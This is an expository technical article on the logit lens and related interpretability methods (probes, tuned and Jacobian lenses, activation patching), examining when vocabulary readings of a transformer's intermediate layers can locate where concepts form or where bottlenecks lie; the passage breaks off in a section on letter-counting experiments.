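# The logit lens and early-layer bottlenecks: locating where concepts form in transformers

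## How the logit lens reads a layer

The logit lens is a method for looking inside a language model. A language model takes in text and scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and normally computes the scores only from the state after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same scoring step to the state after an earlier layer. This produces a ranking of the vocabulary for each layer, and comparing the rankings shows how the eventual answer rises from a rank in the tens of thousands to first place. Researchers have used these rankings to say at which layer a concept forms. Whether the rankings support those claims depends on what the scoring step does to earlier states, since it is not normally applied to them.

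### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the lens relies on only a few of their parts. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One of Meta's Llama models needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching the method to laypeople. Each token gets an embedding, a vector whose entries the model learned in training. The largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the logit lens was first used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings with 1,600 entries each.

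The vectors then pass through the layers, or blocks. Attention, the first part of a layer, lets a token position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, never from later ones. The second part, the feed-forward block or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an addition to it, so a single vector per position runs through the whole stack and collects what the layers add. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_l$ is its value on entry to layer $l$, and $F_l$ stands for everything that layer adds, then

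$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

Through attention, $F_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation doesn't show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, writes the state at any layer as the sum of the embedding and every addition up to that point. A layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

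Two operations, the final normalization and the unembedding, turn the final vector into scores. The common version of normalization, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

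### The formula and the choices it leaves open

The logit lens applies these last steps, unchanged, to an earlier state:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big).$$

The real output uses $h_L$, the state after all $L$ layers, which equals $h_l$ plus the additions of layers $l$ to $L-1$. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that the lens therefore treats the contribution of all the remaining layers as zero. A reading at layer 12 shows what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing to $h_{12}$. The formula gives a result for any vector of the right length, even if that result is meaningless. Whether it means anything depends on the layers sharing a set of coordinates, which the additive stream makes plausible but does not guarantee.

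The researcher runs the text through the model once and stores the residual stream at every layer. They then normalize each stored vector, multiply it by $W_U$, and apply the softmax. This requires no training, but it involves several choices that affect which layer the researcher identifies as where a concept forms.

Using the logit lens requires choosing a token position. Most studies read the last one, since the model's prediction of the next token comes from there. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about family relations, each ending in a phrase like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and read the state at the final "'s", where the next token has to be the relation. But the lens can read the state at any position. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues read the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. *Encoded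 but Unused* (2026) reads positions that hold patches of an image, in a model that takes both pictures and text. Positions inside a picture of a plate gave nothing useful until the middle layers, where they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round", words that describe the patch rather than predict the next word.

The lens scores tokens one at a time, so concepts that need several tokens are harder to measure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the first token of such a word to represent the whole word. Curth and colleagues left out in-law relations because most of their models split those words into several tokens.

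It also matters where within a layer the state is read. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reads it after each layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reads it twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, and once more after the last layer. Since the output of one layer is the input of the next, "the state at layer 12" can mean two different vectors, depending on where the count starts. An error of one layer is serious for a claim about the first or second layer, though harmless for a claim that a word appears two-thirds of the way up.

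Some accounts of the logit lens omit normalization. The formula given by Barez and colleagues, for example, multiplies $W_U$ by the raw state. Datta and colleagues insist on normalizing first, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, give the reason: training fitted the unembedding matrix to normalized vectors. At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's actual output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* confirms that it does for every prompt. This check catches a normalization that was forgotten or applied twice, but it cannot validate the earlier layers, where there is no true output to compare with.

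### An example by hand

In a simple example, a model's vectors have two entries and its vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". The final normalization is RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1, and the residual stream before the last layer is (4, 3).

The mean of the squared entries is (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5, and its square root is about 3.54. Dividing (4, 3) by this root gives (1.13, 0.85). The dot products with the three rows are 1.13 for "cat", 0.85 for "dog" and −1.98 for "the". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.56 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and 0.02 for "the", so the lens's top token is "cat".

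The last layer then adds (−1, +1), which changes the state to (3, 4) but leaves its length unchanged. The same arithmetic gives "dog" 0.56 and "cat" 0.42, so the model outputs "dog".

Without the normalization, the first state would have given "cat" a probability of 0.73. The tokens would still have ranked in the same order, because dividing every entry by the same positive number cannot reorder the logits. Learned gains can change the order because they scale each entry separately. With a gain of one half on the first entry, the lens predicts "dog" from the state (4, 3) after normalization, but still predicts "cat" from the raw state.

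The normalization also discards the length of the vector. The states (40, 30) and (4, 3) give the same reading, but adding (−1, +1) flips the reading of (4, 3) and moves (40, 30) only to (39, 31), where "cat" still leads with 0.54. The effect of a layer's contribution on the reading therefore depends on the size of the state already accumulated in the stream, and a sudden change of top token doesn't necessarily mean that the layer's contribution was unusually large.

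### From a reading to a layer number

Each layer and position has its own reading, which is a distribution over the entire vocabulary. To compare layers, researchers reduce each distribution to a single value. The table lists the usual summaries and their values in the example, where the final answer is "dog".

| Summary | Definition | At (4, 3) | At (3, 4) | Layer it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
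| Top token | token with the highest probability | cat | dog | earliest at which the chosen token leads |
| Rank of the final answer | 1 + number of tokens with a higher logit | 2 | 1 | earliest at which the rank reaches a cutoff, such as the top 10 |
| Probability of the final answer | its share after the softmax | 0.42 | 0.56 | earliest at which it exceeds a cutoff |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p over all tokens | 0.78 | 0.78 | earliest at which it falls below a cutoff |
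| KL divergence from the final output | Σ p_final ln(p_final / p_layer) | 0.04 | 0 | earliest at which it falls below a cutoff |

The last column defines a first-appearance layer, the earliest layer at which a chosen token or concept passes a stated threshold. Even with two states, changing the threshold can change this layer while the model stays the same. "Dog" appears only after the last layer if it has to be the top token, but it appears earlier if it has to be in the top two or have a probability of 0.4.

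Unlike the other rows, entropy does not identify a token. It measures how spread out the distribution is, so a low value means that one token or a small group has most of the probability. In the example, entropy is the same before and after the answer changes. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, computed entropy and the top token for open models and found that entropy dropped around the middle of the stack, while the top token settled on its final value later. The layer where entropy drops therefore does not show where the model settles on a particular token.

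The layer a study reports also depends on which tokens the correct word is ranked against. Curth and colleagues tracked the combined probability of fourteen family words, then checked whether the correct one ranked first in the whole vocabulary and, separately, whether it ranked first among the fourteen. The last test is by far the easiest to pass, because the correct word can rank above the other thirteen at a layer where thousands of unrelated tokens rank above all fourteen. A study that ranks only the permitted answers can therefore report an earlier layer than one that ranks the whole vocabulary.

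A token may also reach the top rank at one layer and lose it at a later one. Hu avoids counting these temporary appearances by recording the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top token equals the final one and stays equal through every later layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, record both the first and the last time the predicted token crosses a rank threshold, and report similar patterns for the two. *Darkness Visible* (2026) includes a table covering 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model, with readings from the tuned lens, a variant with a trained correction for each layer. The correct next token reached first place at some depth for 47 percent of the positions, but held it at the output for only 39 percent. The difference means that for about one position in twelve, the right answer appeared and later gave way to a wrong one. For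 those positions, the layer where the correct token first ranks top is a real feature of the readings, but it can hardly show where the model's final answer formed.

### The 2020 post

The logit lens got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who work on AI safety. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.

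The post applies the output step of GPT-2's largest version to all 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. It takes the states just after a layer normalization and before the learned gains, which differs slightly from the formula that later studies use. The sample text comes from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and a grid shows the top token for each position at every second layer. nostalgebraist describes a typical progression upwards through the grid. The earliest layers often give nonsense, later layers give shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), and the layers after those give better guesses, which the last layers refine. Some texts skip a phase. After "an aut", the top token in the middle layers was "oreceptor", and it later changed to "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top token in the middle layers was "million", and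 the final prediction was a comma, though the text continues with "billion".

Two further views compare each layer with the final output. One gives the rank at each layer of the token that the final output ranks first. By the middle layers, this token was usually near the top even when it was not yet first. The other gives the KL divergence from the final output, which fell abruptly between the input embeddings and the state after the first layer, then declined smoothly. The post's boldest claim, based on this pattern, was that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and works in the space of predictions from then on.

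After readers objected in the comments, nostalgebraist added a correction. KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality. It therefore gives no basis for saying that the state jumps away from the input and then moves steadily towards the output. The jump after the first layer was still there, but far smaller, when measured against the input instead of the output. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

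Part of the original jump occurs because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When applied to a bare embedding, the lens therefore puts nearly all the probability on the current token, while the model's final output predicts the next one. KL divergence penalizes near-zero probabilities very heavily, and here nearly every other token has one, so any first layer that spread the probability out would sharply reduce the divergence. Another commenter offered a second ordinary explanation, which is that the embedding reflects only one token and the rest of the text can first have an effect in the first layer.

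An instructive example in the post is a copying task. The text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later begins the same phrase again, making "plasma" the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but at the position of the prediction, "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers. The information needed for the copy must have been in the network all along, and the correction shows that some of it was at the position of the first "plasma", where the token kept a very good rank through the later layers. The layer at which a word first appears therefore depends on the position examined as well as the word. Someone who looked only at the position of the prediction would have concluded that "plasma" first appears in the last layers.

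nostalgebraist drew the general moral in the post itself, with the caveat that the lens shows some of what a state contains and not all of it. A note from 2021 adds that some other models became much easier to interpret with a modified decoder, an early sign that the plain version does not carry over to every model family.

### Two inferences

Later work often goes beyond that caveat in one of two directions. The first is to move from claims about words to claims about concepts. In their survey, Barez and colleagues illustrate the lens with a figure in which the concept "CAT" emerges before the output layer, although they warn that a decoded token is at most information someone could recover from the state, and may play no part in the computation. Studies that use no vocabulary take a similar step. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) takes two contrasting sets of texts and measures, layer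 by layer, how far apart their average states lie relative to the spread within each set. It interprets the curve as showing where the model begins to "make up its mind" about a concept. Both approaches infer that a concept forms at the layer where the word or contrast first becomes readable.

A sharp change at one layer can also be interpreted as a fixed feature of the network. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave four models multiple-choice questions and looked for the layer where the average rank of the option the model finally chose improves most. In a small Qwen model on one question set, that rank went from 2.31 among four options to 1.04 at layer 25, and accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.70. They call this layer a natural architectural property. Any curve that improves has a steepest step somewhere, so the existence of such a layer proves little. The size of the step and its recurrence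 at layer 25 on all four question sets are better evidence. The layer was less consistent in a Llama model, where it was 18 on three sets and 23 on the fourth.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar kind of curve for Mamba, a network that processes text without attention. Entropy rises from layer 19 to layer 20 and falls sharply at layer 21, which the paper cites as part of its evidence for an information bottleneck at layer 20. The corresponding step in a transformer would be to infer a structural bottleneck from a sudden early change, such as the one after GPT-2's first layer. A structural bottleneck is a narrow set of states through which the model's use of a concept must pass, so that altering them removes that use. The curve alone doesn't test for this, because it measures the states without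 altering them.

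## What must hold for a layer's reading to locate a concept

To get from a reading to a location, a researcher has to assume something about the layers that come after it. Writing the model's real output in terms of an earlier state makes the assumption visible:

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice, because the later layers may add much the same vector to every text and the model may come to rely on it as a constant. In the three-token model used earlier, suppose the later layers always add (−2, +2). A text with the state (4, 3) ends at (2, 5) and gets "dog", while a text with the state (7, 1) ends at (5, 3) and gets "cat".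 The states at layer $l$ already determine which text gets which answer, but the lens shows "cat" for both. A reader using the lens would conclude that "dog" forms in the later layers, even though those layers add the same vector to both texts.

A more serious omission is the later layers' response to the content of $h_l$. Each $F_k$ takes $h_k$ as its input, and $h_k$ contains whatever $h_l$ held. Setting the sum to zero removes the later layers' responses to that content, including any that would convert it into a form the unembedding can use. The lens can therefore locate a concept only if the state holds it, from the layer where it forms, along the direction that raises its word's score. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) states this alignment assumption as the requirement that intermediate layers use the same basis, or set of coordinate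 directions, as the final layer.

Some uses of the lens don't need the assumption. Curth and colleagues preferred the uncorrected version because they wanted to know how close each state is to one that gives the answer without further processing. A correction of zero is right for that question. It becomes an assumption when someone treats the layer found this way as the point where the concept formed.

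### Why layers might share coordinates

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect a common basis. The first is that a layer can pass the stream on unchanged by adding nothing, so content tends to stay in the direction an earlier layer wrote it.

The second reason is weight decay, which is nearly the same as penalising the sum of squared weights during training. If the weights must grow in proportion to the change they produce, a change of size 10 made by a single layer adds 100 to the penalty, whereas ten layers that contribute 1 each add 10 in total. Training should then favour many small changes over one large one.

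A third argument is that the residual stream is additive. What an early layer writes along an output direction reaches the unembedding rescaled only by the final normalization. An early layer that has computed something useful about the next word can therefore raise that word's score directly, and training reinforces this. The lens uses the right directions for content written this way.

All this applies to pre-norm transformers, in which each layer normalizes its input copy of the stream, not the stream itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, had to extend the lens for a post-norm design, which normalizes the stream itself after every addition. Belrose and colleagues describe pre-norm as by far the more common design among leading models.

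However, these arguments are weaker than they look. Neighbouring layers are similar because each step is small, but small turns the same way add up. A direction that turns two degrees per layer is at right angles to its starting point after 45 layers. Belrose and colleagues measured a steady drift between distant layers. The ease of copying ties an early layer to the embedding's directions, which in GPT-2 are also the output directions because the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. For models in general, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* against expecting the unembedding to invert the embedding. Their analysis found some dimensions that only one of the two matrices uses.

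### Why they might not

Training compares only the final output with the text and doesn't penalize an odd lens reading at layer 12. Only the last layers therefore have to align with the unembedding, as Petrowitsch and colleagues stress. In earlier layers, a concept can lie along whatever direction suits the next computation. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other content.

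nostalgebraist had already put the objection in its sharpest form, by imagining a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its states at every layer. No information would be lost, and the lens would show nonsense. How much this proves depends on which rotations a transformer can actually perform.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a transformer with RMSNorm, one can apply the same rotation to the embedding, the unembedding and every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream without changing the output. This works because a rotation preserves a vector's length, and RMSNorm without its gains only divides a vector by a multiple of its length. The gains can be moved into the next matrix. LayerNorm must be rewritten first because subtracting the mean singles out one direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning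 for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, emphasizes that all the layers and the output head must share the rotation. Since the unembedding then rotates with the states, every lens reading stays the same. The lack of a built-in basis is therefore not by itself an objection to the lens.

Rotations are harmful when they differ from layer to layer. Ashkboos and colleagues needed such rotations for their compression method, and to keep the output unchanged they had to insert an extra matrix into every skip connection, the path that carries the old state past a layer. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so a layer could rotate its whole stream only if its update were exactly the difference between the rotated and unrotated vectors. Rotating the whole stream at every layer is possible in theory but seems unlikely in a trained model.

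Moving a single concept to a new direction is much easier. A layer only has to detect content along one direction and write a copy along another, which an attention head or a few neurons can do. So a weaker form of the objection survives, because the layers may share most of their coordinates while the concept under study changes direction between them. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted separate rotations because they saw that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", but this doesn't settle whether concepts change direction. Their method looks for the directions in which the states vary most, and those can change because new content arrives, even if the old content keeps its directions.

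### A concept held in the wrong direction

A hypothetical model has twelve layers and a residual stream of three entries, along the directions e1, e2 and e3. The unembedding row for "France" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "the" is (0, 1, 0), so the third entry affects neither logit. Layer 1 writes +5 along e3 if the text is about France and −5 if it is about another country. The state after layer 1 is then (0, 2, 5) or (0, 2, −5). Layers 2 to 9 don't change it. Layer 10 adds the third entry to the first, which gives (5, 2, 5) or (−5, 2, −5), and layers 11 and 12 add nothing.

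A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a layer's states to predict a label, correctly classifies every text as about France or not after layer 1, because it only needs the sign of the third entry. Through layer 9, the logit lens gives "France" a probability of 0.34 for both kinds of text, because their states have the same length and the same first two entries. After layer 10, the probability is 0.67 for texts about France and 0.16 for the others. Using the probe would therefore locate the concept at layer 1, nine layers earlier than using the lens.

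Both measurements are correct. The lens identifies the layer where the model translates the concept into output form, which is nine layers after the concept becomes available. It misses any use the model makes of the concept in between. If layer 5 used the third entry to choose the grammatical gender of a later word, the model would be using the concept five layers before the lens showed it. Without layer 10, the lens would never show the concept, though layer 5 would still use it. Lincroft and colleagues warn their lay readers that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

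A probe may also detect a concept before the model uses it. If no layer before the tenth takes the third entry as input, the concept goes unused for nine layers, but a probe could score just as perfectly as it would if those layers used the concept.

The Jacobian lens, a later correction, multiplies the earlier state by the average derivative of the final state with respect to that earlier state. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the logit lens is the special case in which this derivative is the identity matrix. In the example, the derivative at layer 1 is the identity plus one extra entry, which adds the e3 component to the e1 component. Multiplying (0, 2, 5) by this matrix gives (5, 2, 5), so the Jacobian lens would show "France" from the first layer.

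The axes in the example were chosen for convenience, and any two perpendicular directions would work. In theory, the individual coordinates of a residual stream have no special significance. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study published by Anthropic, reports that this does not hold in practice and tentatively attributes the discrepancy to the Adam optimizer, which scales its training steps separately for each dimension. It confidently rules out layer normalization and rounding as causes.

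### A word that appears too early

The lens can also place a concept too early. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, the stream at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Where the unembedding resembles the embedding, as in GPT-2, the lens can therefore rank "France" first wherever the text contains that word. Belrose and colleagues found that in two open language models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In such models, a study that looked for a concept's words at positions where the text already contains them would measure only how long the input stays readable, and would put the concept's first appearance at a very early layer.

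Words that are not in the text can appear early for a similar reason. The embedding has a direct path to the unembedding that bypasses every layer, and the scores it produces depend only on the product of the two matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that this path can affect only which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A lens reading at "Barack" could rank "Obama" highly from the start through this path alone, whether the passage is about the president or somebody else called Barack.

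To guard against both cases, a study should read the lens at a token that is neither the concept's word nor a common predecessor of it, and compare texts that end in the same tokens but differ in the concept. A word that rises equally in both sets is not evidence of the concept. The comparison also controls for tokens that the lens favours on every input, a bias that Belrose and colleagues found in GPT-Neo.

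### What extra layers can add

Probes and separability curves, which plot how well two classes of input can be told apart at each layer, do not use the unembedding, so they do not rely on the alignment assumption. However, a rise in the curve is hard to interpret.

Let $C$ be a label, such as whether a text is about France, and let $H_l$ be the states of all token positions at layer $l$. The model computes each $H_{l+1}$ from $H_l$ and nothing else. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

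$$I(C; H_{l+1}) \le I(C; H_l),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the states reduces uncertainty about the label. The full state can't gain information about the input with depth. If a classifier separates two kinds of text better at layer 12 than at layer 3, everything it needed was already in the full state at layer 3, and indeed in the text.

The full state also appears to lose no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all settings of a model's weights, no two prompts produce the same state at the last token, and that training preserves this property. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) applies a result of this kind to GPT-2, where the states after the last layer belong to exactly one input text. Since the model computes those states from the earlier ones, each earlier full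 state must identify the text too. In exact arithmetic, the mutual information is therefore the same at every layer, even if a separability curve rises and falls.

Layers do change how hard the information is to extract. Suppose two entries of a state are each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they agree. The two entries determine the concept, but no linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right. If an MLP then computes the agreement and writes it along a separate direction, a linear probe scores 100 percent, even though the state still carries the same one bit about the concept as before.

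*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information relative to a permitted family of predictors, such as all linear ones. Computation can create usable information, much as decrypting a message does for someone who couldn't break the code. Usable information can therefore violate the data-processing inequality, which still holds for Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that transforming the input adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

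Separability curves still seem informative, because where a concept forms depends on access to information about it. If a concept formed wherever that information was present, every concept would form in the input text, and asking where it forms would be meaningless. A claim about where a concept forms therefore has to specify what can access the information: a linear probe, the unembedding, or the model's own later layers. Access by the first two is easy to measure, but most claims about concept formation are about access by the later layers.

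The inequality covers only the full state. A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from earlier positions. In the family stories of Curth and colleagues, the state at the final "'s" starts with no information about any relative and must end up with the relation. A rising curve at a single position can therefore mean either that information arrived from elsewhere or that information already there became easier to extract. An early jump at the last position may, like GPT-2's, only mark the first arrival of information from the rest of the text. The inequality doesn't cover the average of the states over positions either, because averaging discards information and a later layer can rearrange the states so that the average discards less.

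### What counts as a bottleneck

The word "bottleneck" needs a strict definition because, within one pass through the model, everything after layer $l$ depends on $H_l$ alone. Replacing all of $H_l$ with the states from another text makes the model give the other text's output. Every layer is a bottleneck in this trivial sense, so an interesting claim has to be about a small part of a layer, such as a few positions, a few directions, or the output of a few components.

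Suppose a layer is split into a candidate part $S$ and the rest, $R$. $S$ is a structural bottleneck for some use of the concept if it is narrow and no route bypasses it. No route bypasses $S$ if, for two texts that differ only in the concept, replacing $R$ with its counterpart from the other text while keeping $S$ fixed doesn't change how the output reflects the concept. Replacing $S$ alone must therefore make the output reflect the concept as it does for the other text.

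This is stricter than showing that damaging $S$ worsens the model's answers. If the model keeps two copies of a concept and can use either, destroying one may change nothing, even though it carried the concept. If the model needs two separate pieces of information, destroying either one ruins the answer, even though neither is the only path. Some alterations also break the model altogether, as can happen with changes to outlier dimensions, the few coordinates whose size or variance far exceeds the rest.

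Two bottlenecks exist by construction. If two prompts differ in a single token, the whole difference before the first layer lies in that token's embedding. After the last layer, the next-token prediction depends only on the last position. Curth and colleagues use the fact that restoring either of these states from the original run must restore the original prediction exactly. The first bottleneck matters a lot for claims about early layers. If an experiment changes one word and finds that everything depends on that word's position at layer 1, the result mostly follows from the experiment's design.

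Other authors use "bottleneck" in senses that do not meet this definition. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a "bottleneck activation" because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers before it contain about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and so do the layers after it. That describes the stream's capacity, not the route of any particular concept. In the Mamba study, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, the case for layer 20 rests partly on effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the states spread over. The rank peaks at layer 20 and then falls, which the study interprets as a transition from exploration to compression. But a peak means that the states are spread most widely at the layer the study calls a bottleneck. However the peak is interpreted, effective rank can't show whether a concept has another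 route to the output.

The table lists observations that would help test a bottleneck claim. Most rely on activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the state from another and measures the change in output.

| Procedure | Result that supports a bottleneck | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the candidate states for those of a text with a different concept | The output switches to the other concept | The output keeps the original concept, so another route exists |
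| Keep the candidate states and exchange everything else in the layer | The output still reflects the original concept | The output switches, wholly or partly |
| Alter equally many states chosen at random, by an equal amount | Little happens | The effect is similar, so the model is merely fragile |
| Test unrelated abilities after the alteration | They survive | They collapse along with the concept |
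| Vary the wording and the place of the relevant words | The same component or direction matters | The critical state just follows the changed word |
| Use texts in which several words convey the concept | A narrow set of states still controls the output | The effect is spread over many positions |

The second row is the most demanding and tests the definition most directly.

Patching at many layers can show where information leaves one position and reaches another, if the researcher keeps track of positions. Curth and colleagues explain how to interpret the results. If restoring the changed word's own position still recovers the prediction at some layer above the first, either the information has not yet left that position or a later layer copies it directly from there to the last token. If restoring the last position recovers the prediction before the final layer, the information has already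 arrived and no later layer brings in anything that conflicts with it. At some layers in between, neither position may be enough alone. A third position that recovers the prediction there would be a candidate for a bottleneck. If no position does, the claim that the concept passes through a single one fails at those layers, and the concept is probably passing through several at once.

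## What vocabulary readings show about when words and concepts appear

A layer's addition to the residual stream has as many dimensions as the stream itself, so the unembedding matrix can be used to convert it into word scores too. A feed-forward block outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and the text determines only the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues multiplied each of these vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that the top-ranked words for many of them shared an obvious theme. They concluded that feed-forward blocks build a prediction mainly by raising the scores of suitable words, and much less by lowering the scores of others.

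Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Their prompts left only one sensible next word, which was not English, such as the Chinese translation of a French word. At the last position, the early layers gave almost no probability to the right word in any language. Around the middle layers, the probability of the English equivalent rose, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English than to the others.

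In this experiment, the lens showed the meaning of the coming word before its form, but the change came midway through the layers, at the position where the answer had to appear. An early bottleneck in how a model handles its input should produce a sharp change in the first few layers, in words that describe the input. Recent studies show little sign of such a change.

### Frequent words first

Gupta and colleagues found the clearest early pattern in GPT-2's largest version, which has 48 layers, and three 32-layer models: Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens of English Wikipedia (such as "the" and the comma) for more than 75 percent of the passages, compared with about a third at the output. By the final layer, a different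 token had replaced almost 80 percent of these early top tokens.

The authors call this guess-then-refine. On their account, a model with little information about the context first predicts words that are common in any text, then replaces them as attention adds information from the context.

But these readings come from the tuned lens, which passes each state through a map trained to match the final output. With the plain logit lens, the same researchers found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers instead. They attribute this to the plain lens failing to decode early states. They note that this rarer group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a meaningless ranking would usually have one of them on top.

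The tuned-lens result could also come from how the map is trained. If a state held no information about the next word, a trained map could do no better than output the average distribution, in which frequent tokens rank highest. To test whether training had biased the map, Gupta and colleagues cut the number of training updates for "the" by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still ranked first in the early layers more often than almost any other token. The test isn't decisive, because even rare updates pull the score of "the" towards the same average. The safest conclusion is that early states carry little information about the next word. It is harder to say whether the model itself predicts "the" at that stage.

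This affects a second finding, about parts of speech. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the" or "a", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in Pythia and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The paper's conclusion is that easier words need fewer layers. However, if the early reading is "the" for most texts, texts whose final prediction is "the" will count as early successes. Measuring when the word last rises to the top rank, instead of when it first does, doesn't remove the problem, because a default that happens to be right never has to change. Content words can't benefit from such a default, so layer 20 is the more informative figure, and it lies well past the middle of a 32-layer model.

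### A forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, on 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model received each prompt twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction not to use the obvious word. The paper then plots the probability that the plain logit lens gives to the word's first token at each layer, at the position where the answer begins.

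This probability stays near zero through layers 0 to 21, with or without the instruction and whether or not the model later follows it. It changes visibly only in layers 22 to 27. The final readings below are for prompts where the model would normally produce the word with a probability of at least 80 percent.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the model disobeys | 0.94 | 0.86 |
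| Prompts on which it obeys | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Even when the model obeys an instruction not to say a word such as "Paris", that word rises in the vocabulary readings until about layer 25, then falls. A study that recorded only when words first appear would report that "Paris" had formed, even though the model goes on to say something else.

The sharp change comes in the late layers and concerns the choice of the next word. Part of this pattern follows from the design. The paper sorts its prompts by whether the forbidden word appears in the answer, so the two groups must differ by layer 27. The informative result is that they do not differ visibly before layer 22.

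The model may be making progress toward the target word in layers 0 to 21 even though the word's probability stays flat. The paper describes the target as not yet activated in these layers, but probability is a poor measure of early progress. In a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, a word can climb from rank 100,000 to rank 20 while its probability stays below one percent. A rank curve for the Qwen model might show a gradual rise, like nostalgebraist's for GPT-2, where the probability curve shows a sudden one.

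The paper also divides the forbidden word's final logit into the contributions of each attention and feed-forward block, much as Geva and colleagues scored individual neuron vectors. In the last layer, the feed-forward block adds 12.4 logits to the word when the model disobeys and 9.7 when it obeys, while attention subtracts 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. So the feed-forward block promotes the forbidden word even when the model avoids it, which fits the earlier finding that these blocks mainly promote words.

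### A count that never reaches the output

Datta and colleagues asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models scored close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time. The paper's title, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, describes two findings obtained with different methods and at different positions in the text.

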